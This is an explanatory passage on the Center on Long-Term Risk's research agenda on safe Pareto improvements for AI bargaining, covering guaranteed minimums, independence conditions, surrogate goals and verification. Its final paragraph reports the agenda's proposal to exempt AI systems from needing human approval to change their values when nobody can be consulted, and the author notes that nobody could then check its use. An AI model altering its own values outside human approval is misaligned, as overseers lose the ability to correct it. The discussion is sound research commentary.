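A guaranteed minimum may encourage people to demand more. If the drivers know that a clash will give each of them 2 instead of 0, Straight is never worse than Swerve. It gives 7 instead of 6 if the other driver swerves, and both choices give 2 if the other goes Straight. If both drivers reason this way, they clash every time and get 2 each, compared with an expected 4.67 each in the mixed equilibrium without the guarantee.

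The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The agenda considers two conditions that might prevent the problem. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse.

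An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition. It fails the second if it would have asked for only 50% had it expected the other side to refuse. The first condition wouldn't stop the two drivers from always going Straight, since neither changes its demand because the other takes part. The Center hasn't settled whether agents would also insist on the second condition.

The agenda also reports a flaw in the program that DiGiovanni and colleagues use to guarantee the minimum. The program offers the minimum to anyone who renegotiates, however aggressively, so the other side has little to lose by insisting on more. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but the Center still needs to confirm that the proof works with the change.

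The proof's assumptions may also fail to hold. Agents may not commit at the same time, and an agent that moves first may be able to influence the other. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives this, but the Center hasn't checked the details. The belief that nobody will punish renegotiation may also be wrong. An agent afraid of being manipulated might avoid studying the other's program closely and rely on a rough sign, such as whether the other uses safe Pareto improvements at all. It might then bargain harder with agents that do.

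The agents also have to verify what each other's programs would have done in situations that never arise. Bob needs to know that his willingness to renegotiate hasn't led Alice to demand more, and he can't learn this just by watching what she demands. A surrogate goal might be easier to check, because Bob would only have to confirm that Alice has adopted it and left the bargaining to a system that shares it. But she might have to do this before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the people or systems that chose her demands would have had nothing to lose from threats against the surrogate goal.

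Different safe Pareto improvements can also favour different sides, so the parties may disagree about which to adopt. The guaranteed minimum solves only part of this problem. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements available more often but tended to make bargaining over them harder.

The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against value drift, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve it. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone, and describes the added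 risk as minimal. That may be optimistic, because the exception would apply only when nobody could check whether the system was using it properly.
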